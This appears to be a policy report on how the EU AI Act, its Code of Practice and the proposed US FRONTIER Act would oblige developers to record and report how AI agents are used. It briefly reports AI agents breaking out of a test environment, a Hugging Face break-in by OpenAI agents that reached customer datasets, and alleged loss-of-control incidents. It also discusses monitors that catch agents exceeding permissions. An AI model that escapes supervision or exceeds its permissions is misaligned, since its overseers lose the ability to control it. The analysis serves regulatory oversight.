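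The Code also lists things that can give rise to systemic risk, including the number of business and end users, the tools a model can access and the degree of human oversight. Signatories have to consider these when they identify risks, which strengthens the argument for measuring them, but they can use rough estimates.

### Incidents and public summaries under the Code

The Code requires more detail in incident reports than Article 55 does. A signatory must describe the chain of events, the model involved, the harm, the likely cause and its own response. It must also report any patterns in its monitoring that seem connected with the incident, such as aggregate data on near misses. This is more than the "short and plain statement" SB 53 requires, and it could help an official tell an isolated failure from a growing problem. But the official couldn't calculate an incident rate without the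 total number of runs.

Deadlines for the first report range from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days, for serious harm to health or property. The deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, which include cyberattacks, is five days. The Hugging Face break-in fits that category much better than any of SB 53's four definitions, because the category requires neither an injury nor deception of the developer. OpenAI therefore had a stronger reason to report the event to the EU than to California, although the breach may not have been serious enough to qualify, since the agents reached only five datasets of customer content. The published accounts don't establish whether OpenAI filed a report.

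Signatories send incident reports, safety frameworks and Model Reports through EU SEND, a secure platform for confidential documents, according to guidance from the European Commission. They publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only if and so far as this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The published summary of a Model Report must describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in general terms, but the description of how people have used the model can stay in the confidential version.

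### Who has signed, and what a signature is worth

Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. In the summer of 2025, Meta declined to sign and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission that its own means of complying are adequate. It wouldn't have to write a Model Report, so it might describe how people use its models in another form or not at all.

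Signing a code also binds a company less firmly than a statute does. According to the 2026 amendments, the codes have "limited legal effect" and don't create a presumption that a signatory complies with the Act. A signatory that left the description of use out of its Model Report would break a promise, but the Commission could fine it only for breaching the Act. The Commission would probably argue that the omission showed an inadequate assessment of risks from use. California is stricter on this point, because a large developer that breaks its own framework violates SB 53.

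The think tank CSET says the chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices" in managing risk, which seems fair for its rules on evaluation, outside assessment and reports to the regulator. CSET also says companies must carry out this risk management process around major deployment decisions, such as releasing a model or updating it significantly. Usage plays a smaller part partly because the chapter was written to help determine whether a company should release a model, and records of past use are only one kind of evidence for that.

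### The information requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His firm represents model providers in the EU, so he is well placed to know the date, though his readers include the firm's potential clients. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, which must be too late because Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received the requests.

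Mondaq describes two groups of requests. The first concerned copyright and missing summaries of training content, and the second concerned safety and security, including protection against theft, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models once they are on the market. Nemko Digital, a certification company, also lists "monitoring of model use after public release" as a subject. According to Mätzler, providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

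Within a month of gaining its powers, the Commission asked companies whether and how they monitor use. This is the first known case of a regulator using any of these laws to ask about the subject. The accounts don't show whether it also asked what the monitoring found. A company could answer "Do you monitor how customers use the model?" by describing its methods, without reporting figures such as how many runs last over an hour. If the Commission asked only that kind of question, it would learn which companies have usage data but not what the data contain.

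Companies had to answer the requests, although they were titled "Simple request for information", because Article 91 requires an answer to requests about models whatever the heading. Article 75a uses the same term for optional requests about AI systems.

Borak notes that the requests followed several hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. The Commission is also building secure environments to test advanced models itself (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026). These laboratory tests could show what an agent does when it escapes supervision,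 but they couldn't replace figures on how customers use the model.

By October the Commission was reviewing the replies, according to Arab48, which notes that receiving a request doesn't mean a company has broken the law. The Commission hadn't named the companies. If it found the answers on monitoring inadequate, it could send further requests, evaluate a model itself or require the provider to take corrective measures.

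### What the Commission has said about agents

The Act's rules for general-purpose models don't mention agents by name. The Act's only reference to "Agentic AI" seems to be in Annex XIV, which the 2026 amendments added. The annex lists codes that describe which kinds of AI system a certification body is qualified to assess, and agentic AI shares a code with other "emerging AI technologies". The annex creates no duty for people who make or use agents.

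On its AI Act Service Desk, a help site for companies, the European Commission says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can determine whether it designates the model as a systemic risk. It also cites the Code's passages on agentic use. This suggests that the Commission expects signatories to consider agents when they assess risk and write Model Reports. But the Commission calls these views preliminary, and its guidance can't require companies to file statistical reports that neither the Act nor the Code requires.

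The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, had already argued in *Ahead of the Curve* (June 2025) that the Act covers agents. It read the rules for systemic-risk models as applying to the underlying model, and the rules for AI systems as applying to the agent built on it. It wanted model providers, system providers and deployers to share responsibility, each doing what its position allows. Its reading of who is bound is sound, and the division of responsibility suits cases such as the hospital's booking agent.

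This answer is less convincing for usage data. A law can cover agents without requiring anyone to count them, and the shared arrangement works only if the companies share information. Article 53 requires the laboratory to inform the software firm about the model, but nothing in Articles 53 or 55 requires the software firm or the hospital to report back on how the agent behaves. The Code tries to improve this by having signatories make it easier for other companies and users to report serious incidents to them, but information about ordinary use stays with whoever observes it. A laboratory that wanted complete figures on its customers' agents would have to obtain them by contract, and customers might reasonably refuse to disclose such detailed information about their business.

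## The EU's post-market monitoring of high-risk systems

Of the laws examined so far, only the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems require companies by statute to record how a system runs in ordinary use and to keep analysing it after sale. Those records could supply most of the six usage measures, but they mostly stay with the companies that make and use the system. Authorities can request them, but the public gets only a description of the system, without usage figures. The main duties start in December 2027 and probably won't apply to most agents.

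### When an agent counts as high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

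Software agents will mostly qualify as high-risk through Annex III, which lists high-risk uses. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Software engineering isn't on the list, so a general-purpose agent that writes code and tidies spreadsheets usually isn't high-risk, even though a customer could use it to screen job applications. The hospital's booking agent probably isn't high-risk either, though an agent that decided which emergency patients to treat first would be.

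The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make it harder for providers to keep their systems out of the high-risk category. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently rule out high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service wouldn't help if the provider's own examples promoted it. So a company that sold Model X "for any office task", with a video of it ranking CVs, would probably be selling a high-risk system. The category may not grow much, though, because many providers could write clearer exclusions, which would cost less than complying with the high-risk rules.

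The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and plans to finalize them by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). Even the final version won't bind the courts.

Under the draft, human supervision doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category. An agent that asks for approval before every step and one that works unsupervised are both high-risk if they serve the same listed purpose. The European Commission would also assess linked agents as a whole, so a provider couldn't avoid the rules by having one agent convert CVs and another rank them. These rules are sensible for protecting job applicants, but they make the category depend on an agent's task rather than its autonomy. An agent that orders stock from suppliers overnight could have wide permissions and no supervision without being high-risk.

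The Act exempts some systems with a listed purpose, such as those that only perform a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but it doesn't exempt systems that profile people. Profiling here means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their performance at work, so an agent that scores job applicants would almost certainly not be exempt.

A customer can also turn an ordinary agent into a high-risk one. An employer that uses a general office agent to rank job applicants changes the agent's intended purpose and takes on the provider's duties, including monitoring. Under the European Union's July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, the original provider must then give the employer information and technical help, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. A provider that clearly excludes such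 uses therefore avoids the duty to help, and the monitoring falls to an employer that may not realise it has become a provider.

### The new dates

The Omnibus moved the start of the rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The reasons given in the recitals are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The new dates don't depend on when the standards appear, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension.

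The Omnibus postponed only Articles 6 to 27, except for the Commission's duty to write classification guidelines. Those articles include the rules on classification, logs, deployers and impact assessments. The duties on registration, monitoring and incidents are in other articles, so on a literal reading they have applied since August 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, gives the same reading of the monitoring and incident duties for AI in certain regulated products.

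This probably makes little difference in practice. Article 72 requires providers to check compliance with requirements that don't yet apply. Under the Omnibus, the Act will also exempt systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin, unless their design changes significantly after that date. A provider selling a recruitment agent today can rely on this exemption.

The same rule could delay monitoring well beyond December 2027. The exemption covers a type and model of system, so a provider that sold its first copy in November 2027 could keep selling the same design to new customers without monitoring it. But agents change often, and replacing the underlying model looks like a significant design change, so many would lose the exemption quickly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

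The Omnibus did not change Articles 12, 19, 26, 49, 71 and 73 of the AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes to other parts of the Act. The table applies the four questions to each duty.

| Duty | What it covers | When it applies | Who receives the information | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Events while the system runs | Continuously | Whoever controls the logs; authorities on request | Provider and deployer |
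| Deployer's monitoring (26) | How the system operates | Throughout use | The provider; authorities if there is a risk or incident | Deployer |
| Provider's monitoring (72) | The system's performance and compliance | Throughout its lifetime | The provider; authorities on request | Provider |
| Incident report (73) | One serious incident | Normally within 15 days | A national authority or the AI Office | Provider |
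| Impact assessment (27) | Planned use and its risks | Before first use, with updates | A national authority | Public bodies and some private deployers |
| EU database (49 and 71) | The system, and its use by public authorities | Before sale or use | Mostly the public | Provider and public authorities |

### What the logs record and who keeps them

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring, and let the deployer follow how the system operates. For most systems, the Act doesn't list the events to record. A provider could log every tool call and approval, or only each applicant's final score, and argue that either record was enough to trace what the system did.

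The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Logs for these systems must show when each use started and ended, and who verified the results. A similar rule for agents would produce the second usage measure, the length of unattended runs, and part of the third, the share of actions a person approves. The Commission could recommend this without new legislation, because the Act already requires it to write guidelines on Article 12, and the Omnibus has added Article 26 to what they must cover.

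Under Articles 19 and 26, the provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law, especially on data protection, sets a different rule. If an agent runs on the provider's servers, the provider will hold most of the logs. Six months is long enough to investigate a recent complaint, but an official checking whether agent runs had grown longer over two years might find that the company had deleted the older records.

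Companies don't automatically share the logs. A national authority can ask a provider for access with a reasoned request, and deployers must also cooperate with authorities. Neither article requires anyone to turn the logs into statistics.

### What the deployer must pass on

Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and, "where relevant", inform the provider. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider and the authority, and stop using the system. It must also immediately report any serious incident it identifies, starting with the provider.

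Customers have a weaker duty to pass on ordinary information. Article 72 refers to data that "may be provided by deployers", which doesn't oblige a customer to send monthly figures. A provider can make it more likely that it gets such data through its instructions, for example by telling customers to count how often a recruiter overrules the agent. It could also require the figures by contract. Without such terms, a customer that noticed nothing wrong might never send the provider anything.

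### The provider's monitoring plan

Under the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, a provider must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" relevant data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The purpose is to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, which include accuracy, logging and effective human oversight.

This gives the provider of an agent a good reason to measure approvals and interventions. If recruiters accept 99.8% of the agent's rankings within two seconds, the provider should question whether the recruiters' oversight is effective. Run length and permissions may also be relevant, since both affect how easily a person can follow what the agent is doing. Article 72 also requires an analysis of the system's interaction with other AI systems where relevant, which could cover one agent passing work to another.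 But monitoring only has to be proportionate to the technology and its risks, and the Act doesn't require providers to calculate any particular figure. The Code of Practice's monitoring measures for models have the same weakness.

The provider describes its approach in a monitoring plan, which is part of its technical documentation. It must keep that documentation for ten years and show it to authorities on request, but it doesn't have to publish it. The plan explains what the provider will collect, not what it has found. For example, an official in 2035 might read that a company had planned to count human interventions in 2028, but find that the company had since deleted the logs.

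The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan, with a list of mandatory elements, by February 2026. The Omnibus replaced this with guidance, due by 2 September 2027, including a template that is voluntary according to the recitals. The EU wanted to give providers more flexibility to fit the plan to their organisations.

Making the template voluntary removed the simplest way to make providers of agents collect the same data. A binding template could have required every plan to cover run length and human overrides. The voluntary one can still suggest them, and authorities may ask a provider why it left them out. But two companies selling similar agents can use different definitions, or decide that run length isn't relevant. Even the binding template wouldn't have required providers to publish figures, because it governed only the plan.

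### When something goes wrong

A provider must report a serious incident once it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The report is normally due within 15 days of the provider or deployer becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

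The report goes to the authority in the country where the incident happened. Under the Omnibus, providers of systems that the AI Office supervises report to that office instead, and it must pass the relevant information to the national authority.

A breach of fundamental rights law counts as a serious incident, so a provider would probably have to file a report if its recruitment agent systematically ranked women below equally qualified men. The report wouldn't have to include the number of applications the agent had handled, but an authority could ask for the logs and work out how many people the agent had affected.

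Under Article 77, as amended by the Omnibus, other public bodies, such as those that enforce equality law, can also ask the authority for information or documents that companies keep under the Act, if they need them for their work. The authority must obtain them from the provider or deployer where necessary. Logs seem to qualify, since the Act requires companies to keep them. This could be one of the more practical ways to get records of an agent's ordinary decisions, because an equality body has a clear reason to compare how the agent treated different groups.

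### Planned use in the impact assessment

Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment must include information that resembles usage data, namely the period over which they intend to use the system and how often. It must also describe the groups the system may affect, the risks, and the arrangements for human oversight. The deployers must then notify the authority of the results.

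The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It doesn't cover systems used in critical infrastructure. An ordinary private employer that uses an AI agent for recruitment doesn't have to do the assessment.

The required description of frequency could reveal very little about how an agent is used. In an invented example, a city council might write "every weekday, for about 300 applications a week", which would at least indicate the scale. But if the agent checks an inbox every minute, the council could also truthfully write "continuously". Neither answer would show how long the agent works alone or how many actions it takes for each application.

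The figures are also forecasts. The deployer must update the assessment if it considers that any of it has changed, so a council whose agent went from handling 300 applications a week to 3,000 should revise its description. It doesn't have to report the actual number each quarter or explain how far off its forecast was.

In these assessments, the Omnibus lets deployers refer to, or reuse, relevant parts of the ones they already do under data protection law. The AI Office has to write a questionnaire for the assessments, and could use it to ask separately how often the agent runs, how long it works unattended and which actions need approval. The first question fits easily under the existing heading of frequency, and the last under human oversight.

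### What the EU database shows

Most providers must register an Annex III system in an EU database before they put it on the market. The entry includes the provider's name, the system's intended purpose, a short description of its inputs and how it works, its status, the countries where it is available, and the instructions for use. Most entries are public, but those for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a restricted section. Systems for critical infrastructure go on national registers.

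For an agent, the intended purpose would identify its task, and the instructions might cover what it can do and when a person should step in. The required items do not include the number of customers, runs or human interventions.

Public authorities must also register when they use one of these systems, so anyone could count how many had registered a particular recruitment agent and track that number over time. The count gives crude information about use and covers a small part of the fifth usage measure, tasks and sectors. Each authority's entry must include a summary of its impact assessment, but the summary only has to cover the findings and could omit how often the authority plans to use the system. Private companies don't register their use, so an agent with two public customers and 5,000 private ones would show at most two users in the register.

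Providers that use the exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks still have to register. The Omnibus shortened their entries by removing the summary of why the system isn't high-risk and the list of countries where it is available. Readers can still see which condition the provider relies on, but they would have to persuade an authority to ask for the provider's reasoning.

### An agent that screens job applicants

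Suppose a software firm builds a recruitment agent on a laboratory's Model X and sells it to a furniture retailer. The agent reads CVs, emails applicants to ask about gaps, and ranks them for the retailer's recruiters. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software as an example of high-risk AI, and the draft guidelines would treat such a system as high-risk even though recruiters can overrule it.

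The software firm is the provider of the system and the retailer is the deployer. The laboratory supplies the model, so it has no duty to log or monitor the agent. It must agree in writing with the software firm on the information and technical access the firm needs to comply, and the Omnibus lets authorities fine companies for breaching this duty. The agreement doesn't have to give the laboratory any usage figures.

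The table follows one month of use, after the rules have started and with a design they cover. **The companies and all the figures are invented.**

| Usage measure | What happened | Who could record it | Must a regulator receive it? | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of use that is agentic | The agent handled all 12,000 applications | Software firm | Only on request | No |
| Length of unattended runs | Median four minutes; longest nine hours | Software firm, if it logs start and end times | Only on request | No |
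| Share of actions a person approves | Recruiters approved 5% of 3,100 emails before the agent sent them | Software firm or retailer, if either logs approvals | Only on request | No |
| Tools and permissions granted | Access to the CV database and to email | Software firm and retailer | Only on request | General functions only |
| Tasks and sectors | Recruitment for a retailer | Software firm and retailer | The intended purpose, through the database | The intended purpose, but not the retailer or the volume |
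| Human interventions or stops | Recruiters changed 60 rankings and stopped two runs | Software firm or retailer, if either logs them | Only on request | No |

The software firm operates the agent, so unlike the laboratory, it can see where each run begins and ends. If it designed its logs well, it could fill in almost every row for all its customers. An authority could then obtain figures on all six measures, though it might also have to ask the retailer, and it would need to make its requests before either company deleted its logs.

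The retailer must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. If it used the agent on its own staff, for example to rank people for promotion, it would first have to inform the affected workers and their representatives. People can act on these notices, but the retailer doesn't have to disclose in them that recruiters opened only 800 of the 12,000 applications.

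If a city council used the same agent, it would also have to register its use and assess the impact on applicants' rights. The council would tell the authority how often it planned to use the agent and how people would oversee it, and the public could read a summary of the findings. But the 60 changed rankings would stay in the logs unless an authority asked about them.

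## Frontier safety bills in the US Congress

The frontier safety bills of 2026 would not require developers to report any of the six usage measures. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, because it would give independent assessors access to the largest developers' records. As introduced, it would also stop states from requiring developers to report some of those measures. None of the bills had become law by early December 2026.

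### Who the FRONTIER Act would bind

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) takes much of its structure from the state laws, including the threshold of 10^26 computing operations. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It grew out of their June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, but leaves out that draft's workforce title. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would administer the bill's requirements.

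The bill has three tiers of developer, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it. The first tier includes all companies that train frontier models. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue over the past three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, which probably only a handful of companies reach.

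| Duty | What it covers | When it applies | Who receives the information | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | The model | At release, and after a substantial modification | The public | All frontier developers |
| Incident report | One critical safety incident | Within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that it happened | The Under Secretary; state Attorneys General who opt in | All frontier developers |
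| Internal-use summary | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, unless the Under Secretary agrees to another schedule | The Under Secretary; state Attorneys General who opt in | Large developers |
| Compliance audit | Whether the developer follows its own framework | Yearly | The public and officials, with redactions | Large developers |
| Independent assessment | Whether the framework, monitoring and safeguards are adequate | At least every six months | The Under Secretary in full; the public with redactions | Very large developers |

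The bill would also require large developers to publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. The framework's nine topics closely match California's ten, but leave out the separate topic on managing risks from internal use. As in California, a company could make its own usage reporting enforceable by promising it in the framework. The penalty for breaking that promise would be heavier than in California, because each day of a violation would count separately, at up to $1 million.

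### What the transparency report must contain

The report would have to include eleven items, almost the same list as SB 53's. The bill drops the developer's website and adds a description of any substantial modification. The other ten items cover contact and product details, intended use, restrictions, and the developer's risk assessments and related steps. The closest item to a usage disclosure requirement is "intended utilization", which, as in SB 53, covers the developer's plans. A developer could report that a model is intended for office work without disclosing how many customers had let it run overnight.

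As in Illinois, the risk summaries would have to be machine-readable. The bill's ban on false statements is narrower than California's because it applies only to the transparency report. It doesn't cover the confidential summaries, although general federal law on lying to government agencies probably would. But the ban is broader in subject matter, since it covers everything the report must address. A company that knowingly misstated a model's intended use could break the rule even if the statement had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

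### Whether a new agent counts as a new feature

The company that added a browser agent to Model X in April would probably have to publish a second report under the FRONTIER Act. The bill defines a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed", and its examples are releasing the model's weights, enabling a new kind of fine-tuning, and "adding a new feature to such model". SB 53 probably didn't require a second report, because the company had changed only the software around the model.

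The definition depends on how the company deploys the model, and an agent that can act on websites is a very different deployment from a chatbot. The company might argue that a browser agent is a feature of a product and not of the model, but this makes that argument weak.

The company would have a better argument under the second half of the definition, which covers only changes that make a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. If the January assessment had already tested Model X with a browser and a code runner, the company could reasonably say that the April launch didn't require a new one. The Under Secretary would have to issue criteria for these decisions within 180 days of enactment, so they wouldn't be left largely to developers, as they are in California. Criteria that named new tools, wider permissions or less human approval would settle most cases involving agents. They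 could also determine whether a change of default, such as Anthropic's switch to "auto mode" in Claude Code, requires a report.

A series of such reports would show when a developer's agents became able to send email or make payments. That is useful background to the fourth usage measure, tools and permissions granted, but it doesn't show how many customers turned those abilities on. Growth in use wouldn't trigger a report by itself, and neither would a customer's product launch. If the software firm in the earlier example gave its booking agent access to patients' payment cards, the laboratory wouldn't have to publish a new report.

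### Incidents without an injury

Under California law, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act drops this condition, and its version of the clause reads, in full, "Loss of control of such model." It also drops the condition for unauthorised access to a model's weights.

The Hugging Face break-in would very likely have qualified, since the bill's exception for evaluations applies only to the separate clause on deception. OpenAI could reply that a failed barrier isn't a loss of control if staff could still have shut the agents down. The bill doesn't define loss of control, so this dispute could arise often. For example, it's unclear whether an agent is out of control once it ignores one instruction to stop, or only when nobody can stop it.

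One of the bill's sponsors, Erin Houchin of Indiana, said that an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week was "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would still keep most details of incidents from the public. Only officials with a "specific need to know" and state Attorneys General who opted in could read an incident report. Congress and the President would receive anonymised totals each year from 2028.

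Those totals could still be more informative than California's. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges at least 80 loss-of-control incidents. Few of them would have to be reported under SB 53, but many might under the FRONTIER Act.

The bill also lets the Under Secretary require, by regulation, "any additional information" in an incident report, a power that California's Office of Emergency Services lacks. The Under Secretary could therefore require developers to report which tools the agent had, how long it ran, who had approved its actions and how long it took a person to stop it. The Under Secretary might even require the number of similar runs the developer had that month, which would let officials calculate an incident rate. The clause doesn't limit the additional information to the incident itself, though a developer could object that the monthly total isn't information about the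 incident. This seems the bill's clearest route to usage figures for all frontier developers, but officials would receive the figures only after an incident.

The Under Secretary has a weaker basis for requiring information about agents in internal-use summaries. The Under Secretary may set the "approaches, formats, and procedures" for reports, and could design a form with a field for the number of agents in use. But companies could reasonably argue that authority over the format of reports doesn't include authority to require additional content.

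### What the independent assessor could see

Very large developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary. The organisation would judge whether the developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and safeguards are adequate, both for models used internally and for models used by outsiders. This requirement would take effect a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first organisation with the capacity to take on the work.

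The assessor could access "unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems" and any other information reasonably necessary for the assessment. Policy Gradients, a policy site, describes this as visibility into the developer's "full operations and company records", which slightly overstates the access given the words "reasonably necessary". The access still clearly seems to include usage records, since it would be hard to judge a company's monitoring without seeing what the monitor covers, how many agents it flags and what happens after it flags them.

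Suppose the developer of Model X relies on an automatic monitor to catch agents that exceed their permissions. The assessor could ask how many runs the monitor checked last quarter, how many it stopped, and how long flagged agents kept working before a person reviewed them. It could also ask how many agents had permission to make payments. The answers would cover much of the second, fourth and sixth usage measures. Figures on the use of agents for bookkeeping or marketing would be harder to demand, as they would be in New York and the EU.

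The bill's yearly compliance audit of large developers, like Illinois's, has little to check when a developer's framework is vague. The assessor of a very large developer has a wider task. If the developer had committed only to "monitor for emerging risks", the assessor could report that this was inadequate and recommend a specific limit on unattended runs.

Three features of the bill make it more likely that figures would reach officials:

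- Assessors must list the materials they reviewed and any limits on their access, so a refusal to show logs would appear in the report.
- The Under Secretary and the US Attorney General can obtain the unredacted report and its supporting materials on request.
- To get a licence, an organisation must submit the "metrics" it plans to use, and the Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for assessments.

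If the minimum requirements for assessments included run length and human interventions, under fixed definitions, the government would receive comparable figures from each very large developer twice a year. The bill allows this but doesn't require it. Without such a rule, one assessor might analyse millions of tool calls while another interviewed the monitoring team. The public would get a redacted report, and the bill exempts the documents held by the government from freedom of information requests.

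The assessor would also have no right to see records that only customers hold. If a laboratory can't link a customer's requests into runs, it couldn't tell the assessor how long those runs were, although the assessor might reasonably call that a weakness in the laboratory's monitoring.

Usage figures would also help the Secretary of Commerce use the bill's power to restrict a model's deployment "for particular purposes or uses" if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could, for example, ban unattended runs with access to outside networks while still allowing chatbots. To judge how many customers such an order would affect, the Secretary would need to know how people were using the model. After a critical safety incident, the Under Secretary could require an extra assessment to get this information, but only at a very large developer.

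### What states could still require

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would preempt some state laws, meaning that federal law would displace them. States could not adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about frontier AI risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether this covers laws already in force, but the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* removes most of that doubt by naming SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's law as targets.

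The transparency area includes disclosures about the "deployment of an AI model", if they relate to assessing, monitoring, communicating or mitigating catastrophic risks. So the effect on a state law about usage statistics would depend on its subject and on whom it bound. **The state laws in this table are invented.**

| State law | Would section 9 block it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developers report how many runs exceed an hour unattended, so that officials can watch for catastrophic risks | Almost certainly | It concerns deployment and the monitoring of catastrophic risk |
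| Developers report agent use by industry, for labour statistics | Probably not | It has no clear connection with catastrophic risk |
| Developers report how often children use agents | Probably not | The bill preserves laws protecting minors from AI harms |
| Hospitals report how often staff overrule their agents | No | The bill preserves rules for deployers and users |
| Firms selling agents to state agencies report the agents' permissions | Probably not | The bill preserves rules on state procurement |

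New York's office could probably make a rule like the one in the first row under section 1429 of the RAISE Act. A link to catastrophic risk makes such a rule easier to justify under that act, but would get it blocked under the FRONTIER Act. A state that wanted figures on run length or human approval would do better to give another reason for them, such as consumer protection. A developer could argue that the figures relate to catastrophic risk whatever the state's reason, since the FRONTIER Act's definition of that risk includes attacks with no meaningful human oversight. Courts would have to decide whether the purpose or the content of a disclosure matters more.

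States could avoid that dispute by collecting the figures from deployers. This would work for hospitals, but states would need thousands of filings to get figures that a few AI laboratories could report.

The bill would therefore take a power away from the states without clearly giving it to a federal office. The Under Secretary could obtain usage figures through incident reports and assessments, but would have no general power to require them quarterly. Section 9 has no delayed start, while large developers would have up to a year to publish their frameworks, so there could also be a gap between the two. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which called the bill "the strongest federal proposal to date", asked Congress to leave state laws in place "until their federal replacements are ready", according to Capitol Releases.

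### One national rule or a federal floor

The sponsors argue for preemption because they want developers to answer to one set of rules. Trahan promised "a single, clear national standard", and her co-sponsor Scott Peters contrasted the bill with a "fifty-state patchwork". The technology industry makes a broader argument about cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but the figure depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

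Those numbers cover state AI laws of every kind, while section 9 concerns only frontier risks. The three frontier laws now in place share most of their wording, so a developer can largely comply with all of them using the same documents. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, also argued that conflicting rules burden small businesses most (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That argument is less relevant to a bill whose "large" developers have spent at least $1 billion on AI.

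The case for a single rule is stronger for usage statistics than for safety frameworks. If California counted sessions and New York counted requests, a developer would need two sets of figures, and readers might mistake the difference for a change in use. One federal definition would prevent that without requiring Congress to stop states from asking for more, because a state could adopt the definition and add a measure of its own.

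Opponents of section 9 want a federal floor, which would set a minimum and let states go further. Twenty organisations asked Senate leaders for one in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), urging Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". One signatory, Public Knowledge, had endorsed the FRONTIER Act after the sponsors narrowed the preemption in their June draft (Capitol Releases). An organisation can therefore support the bill without supporting a limit on the states.

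Trahan has since moved towards letting states keep stronger protections. On 19 November she released a summary of an updated bill, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the updated bill calls for "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one.

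A state law requiring usage statistics would have a much better chance under that version. But a developer could still argue that counting unattended runs doesn't protect anyone by itself, so the law is more burdensome without being "more protective". The state could reply that officials need to see a risk before they can protect people from it. Congress could prevent this argument by stating that additional disclosure counts as protection.

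Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the updated bill would also require developers to report more kinds of incidents. Developers would have to disclose recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build new models with few people involved, and submit it to audits. Depending on the bill's text, these disclosures could produce the first federal figures on internal use, at least for AI research. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

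### The other proposals

None of the other frontier proposals comes closer to requiring reports on how models are used. For each proposal, the table gives the closest wording from the bill or from an account of it.

| Proposal | Nearest words | What triggers disclosure | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Systems Transparency Act | "what data their models collect" | A new model or a substantial change | Apparently the public |
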